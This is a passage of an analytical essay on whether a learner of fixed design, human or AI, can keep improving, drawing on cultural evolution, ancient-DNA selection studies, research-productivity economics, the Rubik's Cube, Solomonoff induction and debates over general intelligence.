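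Critics dispute both the example and the model. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their environment and the risks of living off it, and that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment. People who can live on seals and shellfish may have good reasons to give up fishing. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues objected that the learners in Henrich's model all copy the best performer, whereas people in small societies learn a great deal from their parents. They also pointed out that several studies of recent hunter-gatherers find no link between population size and tool complexity, and that estimates of prehistoric populations are too poor to settle the matter.

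Tasmania is a poor test of Henrich's view by itself, because it is a single history in which isolation, climate and diet all played a part. Some better evidence for his view comes from Oceania. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies there in 2010, a small sample, and found that the larger populations had more kinds of fishing gear, and more complicated gear. Larger populations and more contact probably help knowledge accumulate, but how much they help is unknown.

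However, a large population can't make up for a lack of ability to learn. Dean and colleagues left group size out of the explanations they tested because that explanation depends on individuals already having the necessary mental abilities. A much larger population of chimpanzees would presumably still use only simple techniques such as nut cracking.

### Children who made a language

In Nicaragua, contact between deaf children produced a new language within a few years. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up in hearing families, seldom met one another, and used home-made gestures that only their relatives understood. In 1977 a special school in Managua brought about fifty deaf children together, and hundreds more came over the next few years. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish through lip-reading and finger-spelling. But the children began to combine their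 gestures into a shared system on the buses and in the playground. Younger children learned this system from the older ones and turned it into a richer language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied one part of this development by asking thirty deaf signers, who had joined the community at different times, to watch a cartoon and retell it. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans describing this in Spanish usually gesture the wobble and the descent in a single movement, and the oldest signers often combined them in one sign too. Those who had arrived later tended to use a separate sign for each. Separate signs are more useful because a signer can combine either one with other signs to describe new events. The later arrivals could not have simply copied this habit, since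 it was much less common among the people who taught them.

In this case, learners produced content that nobody gave them, in far too short a time for their genes to change. Deaf children who grow up without other signers develop gestures but not a full language, so the learners also depended heavily on each other. They started with families and objects around them, and presumably with whatever inductive bias towards language humans inherit. Herrmann and colleagues suppose that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the mental skills that distinguish us from apes.

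### Natural selection since the first farms

Twenty years is too short for natural selection to alter a population noticeably, but ten thousand years is not. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, together with that of 6,438 modern people. For each genetic variant they fitted the equation

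ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + st + g.

Here p is how common the variant was in the population a person belonged to, t is time, a is a constant, and g accounts for how closely the people in the sample are related. If s differs clearly from zero, the variant became steadily more or less common in a way that migration and chance do not explain. The researchers found such variants at 479 places in the genome, many connected with immunity.

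Most mental traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so the researchers also calculated polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. The average scores changed as follows, in standard deviations of the modern score.

| Score for | Change over ten thousand years |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
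| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

They found no change in the score for brain volume, although brain volume and years of schooling share some of their genetics.

Migration can easily produce a false trend in such scores. A simple regression showed a huge change in the score for height, but it disappeared once the researchers allowed for ancestry. They therefore repeated the analysis for schooling with weights from East Asian studies, which the history of European migration cannot have distorted, and found the same trend. Parents' genes also affect the home a child grows up in, so a variant can be associated with longer schooling without affecting the child's own brain. When the researchers used weights from comparisons within families, which matter for this reason, the trend remained,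 but the evidence for it was much weaker.

Even if the trend is real, it is hard to say what selection favoured, because the scores predict schooling and IQ, which nobody measured in the Bronze Age. Many of the variants that raise these scores also lower risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The researchers also tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from other influences, such as persistence, and found no significant difference between the trends. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, an analysis of 3,244 ancient people, also found that a score for general cognition had risen, while a score based on language-related variants in certain fast-evolving regions of DNA had stayed flat. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a review that predates the work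 of Akbari's group, describes the evidence on income and education as conflicting.

A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in a score predicts a smaller rise in ability. Suppose the score accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in test results today. Its correlation with the results is then √0.05, or about 0.22, so the predicted rise in the results is 0.74 × 0.22, or about 0.17 standard deviations. This is about two and a half IQ points. The true change could have been larger if many variants too weak for the score to capture moved in the same direction, or zero if the variants had different effects on early farmers.

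If average ability had risen by a full standard deviation, which is a generous assumption, one person in 44 would now reach a level that one in 740 used to reach, about a 17-fold increase. Over the same period, the world's population grew more than a thousandfold, from a few million to eight billion. Most of the increase in the number of exceptionally able people would therefore still have come from population growth, which was made possible by better ways of producing food and preventing disease.

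The timing fits a genetic explanation of technology even less well. Akbari and colleagues found that the trends in the three genetic scores, for intelligence test results, income and schooling, had largely faded by about 2,000 years ago, long before printing, steam engines or computers. Even if the intelligence score had kept rising at its average rate for the whole period, it would have risen by only 0.02 standard deviations in the last three centuries. In Iceland, selection lowered the schooling score during the past century.

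These results cover only one part of the world, and nobody has comparable data for most of the others. But people in Mexico and the Andes invented farming independently, and their ancestors had separated from those of West Eurasians long before anyone farmed. Children from societies that never took up farming can learn to read, write software and fly aircraft if they have the chance. So any change that selection made in West Eurasians after the ice age can't have been required for learning these things.

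The claim that human knowledge grew while the brain stayed the same is almost exactly true of the last few centuries, and close to true of the ten thousand years before them. Fossils don't settle whether it holds for the first quarter of a million years of our species, and it is false if we start from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. The argument from culture doesn't depend on the earlier periods, because nearly all of science and engineering comes from the last few centuries. But a long evolution had already made the brain that produced them unusually good at learning from other people.

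## Does human history show that a fixed learner can keep improving?

Hall and Byrnes both infer from the growth of human knowledge that a machine that learns as well as a person could get at least as far as humanity has without a better design. Hall bases this on the scientific community, which has kept learning for centuries, and Byrnes bases it on the brain design that all scientists share.

### Hall's community and Byrnes's brain

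Many AI researchers used to call it a "bootstrap fallacy" to think that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Every system built to do so, including Eurisko, had eventually stopped improving. Hall replied that science is a learning system that has not stopped improving. His argument has roughly these steps.

1. One person can learn only a limited amount, because people store memories slowly, probably have limited room for them, and grow old and die.
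2. The scientific community escapes these limits, since new members carry on from the old ones.
3. Science seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn. Accepted theories sometimes hold scientists back, but in the long run scientists replace them.
4. Every member of the community has a human brain, so the community needs nothing better than human-level minds.
5. Engineers who can build a human-level machine can also build one that works as a scientific community does.
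6. Such a machine could therefore go on learning without limit.

Hall noted that much of science, such as the mathematical theory of the universal computer, is remote from anything our ancestors needed to understand. Physics even requires people to suppress what they were born to believe about up, down and solid ground. Scientists can therefore acquire kinds of knowledge that evolution did not prepare them for. But modern science is only about four centuries old, and it may have a limit that it hasn't reached yet. Hall's evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that a community of human-level machines could go at least as far as science has gone.

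Byrnes's argument, in *Foom & Doom 1*, starts from the individual brain.

1. All people have basically the same design of brain, and it is simple enough for the genome to specify.
2. Without modification, brains of this design invented farming, science, computers and rockets.
3. None of these has any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah, so evolution can't have prepared the brain for each of them separately.
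4. A machine could run a learning algorithm of the same kind.
5. Copies of that machine could therefore work out how to do new things, as people do, and nobody would have to redesign them for each new field.

Byrnes thinks that nobody will have to develop algorithms for future robots, because a sufficiently good learner will pick up each robot as a person does. A person who wants to operate an unfamiliar type of remote-controlled robot just tries, and gets much better within a few hours. He says that economists, by contrast, expect people to develop the algorithms, and many AI researchers expect AI to do it.

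Byrnes does expect one major redesign first. He believes that language models will never learn as people do, and that someone must discover a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. Once a system of the new kind does anything clearly impressive, he guesses that between zero and thirty person-years of further research will take it to superintelligence, meaning an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, as putting millions of person-years into the same gap. He compares this progress to that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. It took a lot of work to get it to the level of a skilled human player, and very little more to get it far beyond. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine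 whether it had won, and scientists have no equivalent way to check their results. But the argument from the brain doesn't depend on his forecast about language models, because it would also apply to a language model that came to learn as well as a person.

### Did any single mind improve?

Billions of people, each working for a few decades, took humanity from farming to rockets. A single person with ten thousand years to study might have learned much less, for at least three reasons: the number of people at work grew, they divided the work among themselves, and young people kept replacing old ones.

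More people searching for ideas means more ideas for everybody, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) uses this as the basis of a theory where long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers, and so ultimately on population growth. He attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to rising population, and most of the rest to more education, better use of people's talents, and a rising share of people in research. None of these required better brains, but none can continue for ever. The share of people in research, for example, can't exceed 100 per cent.

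The young may matter because people become set in their ways. Hall observed that humans learn a great deal in childhood, in phases such as the one for language, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. He wondered whether a single mind might get stuck even if it had unlimited memory and never aged. Science has often depended on mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the prevailing view in geology. Hall answered that individuals often start from the wrong assumptions, but a community can try many sets of assumptions until one fits.

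An AI developer could reproduce all of this without changing how the system learns. Many copies of one system could work at once and specialise in different fields. The developer could also start new copies with blank weights and educate them. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could go from random weights to adult ability in a couple of weeks, so a new generation might arrive every month instead of every thirty years. Hall thought that self-improvement would need such a community, and concluded that self-improvement would take off more slowly than others feared.

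The variety among people is harder to reproduce. People differ in their genes as well as their education, so "one brain design" covers a range of somewhat different learners. Hall thought the average human mind might fall just short of what unlimited improvement requires. He roughly estimated a research scientist's IQ at 140 and asked whether a speeded-up machine with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done. A developer could avoid this problem by copying an unusually able learner, but identical copies with the same education would have the same blind spots. Different random starting weights and different teaching would make them diverge, though nobody knows whether this would make up for the lack of inherited differences like those among people.

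Byrnes also lists ways a machine could go beyond a human community. He presents them together as room for improvement, but some would change the learning machinery.

| Improvement | Scale or redesign |
|---|---|
| More neurons | Scale |
| Higher speed | Scale |
| More copies | Scale |
| More curiosity, and less interest in status and gossip | Redesign, if it changes the training signal |
| Merging what several copies have learned into one set of weights | Redesign, if the original code has no way to do it |
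| More of whatever makes geniuses so able | Unknown |

The first three would be enough to produce a very large community of very fast thinkers. It is less clear how quickly such a community would progress if its members never learned any better than people do.

### How fast a fixed community slows down

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep an economy growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of American productivity with the amount of research behind it. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster. They found a similar pattern in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. In slightly simplified form, their equation is

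g = cL / A^β.

Here A is productivity, used as a measure of useful knowledge, g is its annual growth rate, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as knowledge accumulates. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same growth rate forever.

Growth per researcher, g/L, equals c/A^β, so it falls β times as fast as A rises. Across the economy, A grew by about 1.5 per cent a year while growth per researcher fell by about 5 per cent. Dividing 5 by 1.5 gives a β of a little over 3. For computer chips, β is only 0.2, even though doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year, so the extra difficulty was small compared with the progress.

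Now suppose that the number of researchers stops growing and that nobody improves their brains. If A starts at 1 and first grows at a rate g₀, the equation has the solution

A(t) = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β).

With β = 3 and initial growth of 2 per cent a year, A after a century is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9, times its starting value, and annual growth has fallen to 0.3 per cent. If growth had stayed at 2 per cent, A would be 7.4 times its starting value. Other values of β give very different results.

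| β | Estimated for | A after 100 years | A after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (constant growth) | 7.4 | 485 million |
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 5.4 | 3,125 |
| 3 | The whole economy | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 7 | Corn yields, on one measure | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Progress doesn't stop in any of these cases. With β = 3, A doubles in 117 years, again in another 933, and again in about 7,500 more, with each doubling taking eight times as long as the last. A fixed community of fixed learners would keep improving, but after the first few centuries its members might hardly notice the improvement. Human history doesn't contradict this, because the human community was never fixed in size while knowledge was growing quickly.

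If the number of researchers, L, grows steadily by n per cent a year, A eventually grows by n/β per cent a year. With β = 3, A can keep growing by 2 per cent a year only if L grows by 6 per cent a year, which is about 400-fold in a century. A human population can't grow that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers can grow as fast as people build computers to run them.

A single large increase in L also helps a great deal. Multiplying L by a thousand has the same effect in the equation as making time run a thousand times faster, so A reaches 3.9 after one year instead of a thousand, and 18 after a century. In practice, a thousand times as many researchers would often duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues also tried a version in which L is raised to the power of three-quarters. In that version, a thousandfold increase in L has the effect of only a 178-fold increase, and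 A reaches about 10 in a century. Faster thinkers would avoid the duplication but would still have to wait for their experiments, since corn takes a season to grow and a clinical trial can take years.

Growth in knowledge can also increase the number of researchers. Suppose that every time A doubles, people can afford to run eight times as many AI researchers. With β = 3, the next doubling is also eight times as hard, so the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays constant. If each doubling lets people run more than eight times as many, growth speeds up. Farming started a similar loop among people, and neither loop requires a redesigned learner.

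All of these figures depend on β, and economists disagree about its value. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, warns that poor data and mistaken models can make such estimates highly uncertain. Even for a single crop, cotton, one measure of research gives a β of 2.5 and another gives −0.9, which would mean that research was getting easier.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom's group, they argue, inferred the difficulty of finding ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and other factors. They counted patents instead, using records of all private American employers since 1977, and found that patents per dollar of research went up. A 10 per cent rise in a firm's research spending went with a 2.6 per cent rise in its patents at the start of the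 period and 4.8 per cent at the end. Firms with more new patents also continued to grow faster, which suggests that the patents had not become worthless.

If we count each patent as an equal addition to knowledge, this result implies a β below 1, because new knowledge per researcher is cA^(1−β), which rises with A only when β is less than 1. A fixed community whose knowledge initially grows by 2 per cent a year would then at least triple it in a century, whereas with a β of 3 it would not quite double it. But patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and may leave out the ones that matter most for growth. The figure of 3 is probably best taken as an estimate of how hard it is to raise productivity in a modern economy, and may be a poor guide to how quickly a community of machines would learn.

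### The burden of knowledge

Some of the slowdown may occur because researchers are mortal. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, reported in 2009 that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were getting bigger. His explanation, as Bloom and colleagues summarise it, is that people must learn more and more before they can add anything new. He called this the burden of knowledge. A scientist who works until 65 has forty years for discoveries after reaching the frontier of the field at 25, but only thirty after reaching it at 35. Researchers can shorten their education by specialising, but then they need more colleagues for each project.

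It might seem that better education could make up for this. Charles Jones explains why it probably can't. If each year of study makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, twenty years make that researcher about 2.7 times as productive. But the next generation also starts from nothing and also studies for twenty years, so it ends up at the same level. He describes the growth of a person's skill h by

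dh/dt = uh^ψ − δh,

where u is the share of time spent learning, δ is the rate at which skill decays, and ψ measures how much existing skill helps a person acquire more. If ψ is less than 1, skill levels off at the point where losses cancel gains. If ψ is exactly 1, skill can grow exponentially, but then someone with twice the skill must learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence that people do.

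Machines could avoid much of this burden. An AI has to reach the frontier of a field only once, because every copy can then start there, and none of them retires. An AI that never lost any skill would have a δ of zero, so its skill wouldn't level off even when ψ is less than 1, though it would grow more and more slowly. Some of what makes research harder for people would therefore not apply to an AI, even one that learned no better than they do. This assumes decades of successful continual learning, which is still difficult for neural networks.

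A developer would also have to choose between copying an AI that is already an expert and training a new one, a choice human communities don't have because they can't copy people. Copies inherit the expert's habits along with its knowledge, so they may all get stuck at the same point. Newly trained systems might approach a problem differently, but each has to learn the field from the beginning.

### Solving the Rubik's Cube

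In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell suggested that advanced AI might be just a tool that displays plans the way Google Maps displays routes. He imagined that its predictions would come from a function about as good as a human, running on better hardware. In his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky objected that running the brain's own planning methods with more computing power would not be enough to beat humanity's best solutions. He used the Rubik's Cube to argue that people do their best work by creating something that thinks differently from a brain.

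A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions. It is easy to check where a series of moves leads, but nobody can tell by looking how many moves apart two positions are. In 1979 the mathematician David Singmaster had a method that could solve any position in at most 277 moves. Other mathematicians soon reduced this to 160 and then 94. In 1980 Morwen Thistlethwaite reduced it to 52 by dividing the solution into four stages, each allowing fewer kinds of turn than the last. No stage has more than about 1.1 million cases, few enough for a computer to list. Herbert Kociemba reduced the four stages to two in 1992, and three years later Michael Reid used Kociemba's stages to prove that 29 moves are always enough. After another fifteen years, researchers reduced the number to 20, which is the minimum because some positions need that many.

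This took several people thirty years. Yudkowsky argued that they succeeded only because they could understand the puzzle's deep structure and then write programs that ran "a different and superior cognitive algorithm". To outdo them, an AI would therefore need to be able to do original computer science and write its own code. But he also acknowledged that people had done all this without modifying themselves.

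Yudkowsky went too far in saying that a human brain can't produce a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by its native method of planning, at least if "native" includes what people can learn. Some contests give competitors an hour to find the shortest solution they can without a computer. According to Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*, Wong Chong Wen of Singapore averaged 19.33 moves in March 2026, with solutions of 18, 19 and 21 moves. The shortest possible solution to a random position averages about 17.7. *Radomil Baran breaks fewest moves world record*, a news item from a speedcubing shop, says that the best solvers use a method much like that of the computer programs, only far more slowly. Yudkowsky's point still holds for the guarantee that 20 moves are always enough, which people could not have established without computers.

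Computer programs that people write are learned content, as a slide rule is, because they don't change how anyone's brain forms memories or acquires skills. A program written by an AI would also be learned content, however quickly the AI could call on it, unless it replaced the AI's learning machinery. People began to write programs that learn only in the twentieth century, so the printing press, calculus and the steam engine were developed without them.

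The Cube is therefore a better example of what a fixed learner can achieve than of why it needs redesign. But the learner must be able to make and use tools. An AI that couldn't write and run programs would have to do everything in its head, like a mathematician without a computer or even paper.

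## Can one general learner learn whatever another can?

Human history shows how far learners of one design have got, but it can't show that they will never reach a limit. Mathematicians have described an ideal learner that can pick up any pattern a computer program could produce, and have worked out how much worse it does if someone builds it on the wrong design. The number of extra mistakes is usually modest, but the extra time can be so great that the ability to learn any such pattern means very little in practice.

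### An ideal predictor

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction, which researchers now call *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose that everything a learner observes arrives as a string of 0s and 1s, and that it has to keep predicting the next one. Solomonoff's predictor treats every possible computer program as a theory of where the string comes from. A program that is l bits long gets a weight of 2^(−l), so a theory ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. The weight of a string x is then

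M(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

After seeing x, the predictor compares M(x0) and M(x1), the weights of x followed by a 0 and by a 1. If M(x1) is three times as large, it predicts a 1 with probability 3/4. Any program whose output contradicts the observations drops out of the sum. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the method follows Epicurus in keeping every theory that fits the facts, and William of Ockham in preferring the simple ones.

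Solomonoff later proved a limit on the predictor's errors. Let μ stand for the true probabilities in some environment, and K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes them. In the form that Hutter gives in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the limit is

expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² < (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The total covers every prediction the learner ever makes. Since (ln 2)/2 is about 0.347, an environment with a 10,000-bit description can cause a total squared error of at most about 3,470, so the errors must shrink towards zero. This holds for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and the learner needs no information in advance about which one it is in.

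The proof tracks the share of the total weight on the true description of the environment. This share starts at about 2^(−K(μ)) and can never exceed 1, so its natural logarithm can rise by at most K(μ) · ln 2. A prediction that is off by d raises the logarithm by at least 2d² on average. The expected sum of all the d² is therefore at most half of K(μ) · ln 2.

### A different machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so K(μ) does too. But one universal computer can run another's programs if it first loads a translator. A program that is 500 bits long on one machine is therefore at most 500 bits plus the length of the translator on the other. This is the *invariance theorem*: for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

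K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

Suppose translating programs between two machines takes a 1,000-bit translator in each direction. The two values of K(μ) then differ by at most 1,000, and the two limits on total squared error differ by at most 0.347 × 1,000, or about 347. A learner that gives a probability of one half to something certain makes a squared error of one quarter, so 347 is the total error from about 1,400 such guesses. That difference is negligible for a learner that makes many millions of predictions.

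The choice of machine is part of the learning machinery because it determines which theories count as simple. Replacing U with V would therefore be a redesign that changes the predictor's inductive bias. According to the theorem, the better machine can lower the limit on errors by a fixed amount, but it can't let the predictor learn a subject it couldn't learn before.

The fixed amount can still be large. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that someone could build a machine with a long, arbitrary number in its hardware, and that number would then count as simple on that machine. They want to allow only "natural" machines, meaning those with a short translator to some agreed reference machine, but they admit that choosing the most natural reference machine is circular. If the learner has seen only a short sequence, a suitable choice of machine can make it predict anything.

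Their remedy is to give the learner more background knowledge. If it treats everything it has ever observed as the start of the sequence, the sequence is long and the choice of machine matters little. Their example is an environment that repeatedly shows one complicated image. Describing the image takes about a million bits, so the limit on errors is very high at first. But after seeing the image once, the learner needs only a very short theory, "the same again", and makes hardly any more mistakes, much as if the image had been built into the machine.

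### The cost of searching

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Hall mentions a proof that relies on self-reference. Suppose a program could make Solomonoff's predictions exactly. We could then write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the bit to which the first assigns the lower probability. The first program would predict every bit wrongly, even though the sequence comes from a program only slightly longer than itself.

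The argument works against any predictor that is a computer program, and against a human brain too if a computer could simulate it. A different learner could predict the sequence perfectly by running the first learner and reversing its answers. Strictly speaking, no computable learner can learn everything that every other one can. But an environment that always reverses a learner's predictions has to do at least as much computing as the learner. Weather doesn't depend on what a meteorologist will forecast, though a rival in a game might try to predict what a player expects and do the opposite.

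Hall is hopeful because nothing seems to prevent ever better approximations to the ideal. A single fixed program can produce them by running all possible programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that fit the data. The learner then needs only more running time, which is a matter of scale rather than redesign. However, nobody can tell at any given moment how close the approximation is.

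The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a related method, *Levin search*, for problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter (2007) introduces it in *Algorithmic Information Theory* with an example of two programs. If we don't know which will solve a problem faster, we can run both at half speed and stop when either succeeds, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does this with all programs at once, giving a program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. If the right program is 50 bits long, or about six typed characters, the search takes about 2^50 times as long as the program would by itself. If the program needs one second, the search takes about 36 million years.

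Hutter also designed a method that avoids this multiplication and works even when answers are hard to check, but it adds an even larger fixed delay instead.

Learned content can reduce the cost enormously. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, start from a point Solomonoff made in the 1980s, that someone who has solved many problems can describe the next solution more briefly by reusing parts of earlier ones. They prove that the greatest possible speed-up from past data is given by

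log₂(speed-up) = the number of bits of information that the data contain about the solution.

If experience supplies 30 of the 50 bits, the search is about a billion times faster and takes 12 days instead of 36 million years. But experience can't supply more bits than there are in the shortest description of the process that generates the tasks.

Achille and Soatto also point out that a universal solver needs no learning to be right every time. It could prove any provable theorem by listing all possible proofs and checking each one. They call such systems savants. Even a short program can therefore solve anything eventually, so this ability does not distinguish a good mathematician. Their results apply only where someone can check the answer, and they acknowledge that most real problems also require learning what counts as a good answer.

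### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

Critics of general learners often cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) set out two of them in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The first is about learners that study labelled examples and then label new ones as yes or no. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of the new examples right. Suppose there are two new examples, whose labels could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four are equally likely whatever the learner has seen, any answer will be half right on average. A learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far therefore does as well as one that follows the pattern.

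According to the second theorem, which involves no averaging, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner will do perfectly.

The first theorem assumes a world without patterns. Rathmanner and Hutter question whether someone who has seen only black ravens should expect the next to be white as much as black. Goldblum and colleagues likewise point out that fewer than one random string in 10^29 can be shortened by even 100 bits, but real data sets can usually be shortened a great deal. The real world is evidently not a random draw from all possible worlds. Our evidence for this comes from past experience, so using it to prove that patterns will continue is circular, as the philosopher David Hume noted in the eighteenth century. But everyone, including the critics of general learners, has to assume that patterns will continue in order to learn anything.

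Goldblum and colleagues tested whether each subject has its own kind of pattern and needs its own kind of learner by training image-recognition networks on tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small picture, with one number per pixel. Such data have no spatial structure, so the networks' bias towards local patterns should have been useless. The networks still learned, and the researchers could prove that they would do much better than chance on new rows. They attribute this to the networks favouring simple patterns, which real data also tend to have. GPT-3 also favoured simple patterns, as did untrained language models.

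A single program can also contain many learners and use whichever does best on examples held back for testing. Suppose it tries a million learners on 10,000 such examples. According to a standard formula that Goldblum and colleagues use, the winner's true error rate is, with 99 per cent probability, at most

√((ln 1,000,000 + ln 100) / 20,000) ≈ 0.03

above its error rate on the test, or three percentage points. So a learner can need different biases for different subjects without anyone having to redesign it. But it has to run a million learners to find the best.

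Hall describes a version of the objection that doesn't depend on a random world. A learner needs a strong bias to learn quickly, but the stronger its bias, the fewer things it can learn and the more easily it gets stuck. So any learner fast enough to be useful would have limited generality. Hall replies that people's general learning ability also has a bias, but they build it up through experience, so it doesn't tie them to any particular direction.

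A bias only slows learning if it gives the right theory some weight, but prevents it if it gives that theory none. Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every theory that a program can express, so enough evidence can always overcome its bias. But a program that can only fit straight lines will never learn that a thrown ball follows a curve, however much data it gets. A learner with this second kind of bias must be redesigned to go further, unless it can write itself a tool that doesn't share the bias. We can't tell from the theory which kind of bias a human-level learner would have outside the subjects that people have mastered.

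### Finite memory

A universal computer needs unlimited memory, which neither people nor machines have. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued publicly about this. LeCun had said that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he maintained that a general architecture can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI models come close to this.

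LeCun and three other researchers answered a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is the wrong question, because with the memory, time and attention it has, it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. People feel general, they say, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is chess, where even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever, is far weaker than an ordinary computer program.

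They are right that a human brain can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. An arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 symptoms has to cover 2^60 combinations, which takes about 10^18 bits. If a brain stored ten bits in each of 100 trillion synapses, it would hold 10^15 bits, about a thousandth of what the rule requires. But nearly all of these rules are random tables, like the patternless worlds of the first no-free-lunch theorem, and no other learner with the same memory could store them either. A doctor needs only rules that have some reason behind them, and those are usually much shorter. The argument therefore shows that memory limits every learner, but it does not show that the human design excludes anything worth knowing.

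Chess is a better example, because its rules are simple. LeCun says people are limited at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play at once. A player with a notebook and unlimited time could make up for some of this by working through as many positions as a computer. But a notebook may not help with an idea that makes sense only when someone has all its parts in mind together. People get around this by learning to treat a familiar group of parts as one thing, as a reader does with the letters of a word. Nobody knows whether this always works. Giving an AI more working memory of the same design would count as scale.

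Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a learner with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because each would get almost none of the energy. This counts against a system that has to be ready for every task in advance, but not against one that can learn each task when it needs to. A student who could become either a surgeon or a pilot doesn't have to train as both. They recommend judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn, so they disagree with Hassabis more about whether to use the word "general" than about what learners can do.

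### Are people universal?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. He argues by analogy with computers. Once a computer has a small set of basic operations, further features make it faster or more convenient but don't extend the range of what it can compute. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is similar, in that a mind either lacks it or can use it on any subject. On his view, if aliens or machines understood something we did not, it would have to be because they had more speed or memory, and we could make up for that with computers of our own. He thinks that saying some things are permanently beyond us amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he rejects as an appeal to the supernatural.

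This last step is doubtful. Something humans can't understand could still have a good explanation that other minds could grasp, just as tides have an explanation that no chimpanzee will ever understand. Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so they never had the ability he considers universal. But his case then depends on there being no intermediate kinds of explainer, and he supports this mainly by comparing explainers with computers. Ordinary computers are universal in what they can compute but, as Deutsch stresses, do not create explanations, so universality in computing isn't enough for universality in explaining.

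Some evidence about the brain also suggests a general learner. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part learned to see, though not quite as well as the usual one. Some blind people have learned to use "visual" areas of the brain to find their way by clicking and listening for echoes. Goldfeder and colleagues list echolocation among the things people can't do at a high level, so these people are a partial exception. But ferrets have a flexible cortex and don't do science, so a flexible cortex can't be enough to make a mind universal.

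Hall defines universality differently from Deutsch, as a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. A program could do this without being able to learn whatever any other learner can. For example, it might keep finding better ways to factor numbers forever and never learn any biology. Hall moves from the first ability to the second when he concludes that people, if universal, can in theory learn anything another universal learner can.

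Hall begins with the case against a universal learner. Crows, parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats house-train their kittens. But there is a clear limit to the concepts each species can form, and chimpanzees would never build a chimpanzee-level AI however long they worked on it. People may have a limit too, though a higher one. No one has observed a mind that is certainly universal, so Hall thinks those who believe in one must show how it could work.

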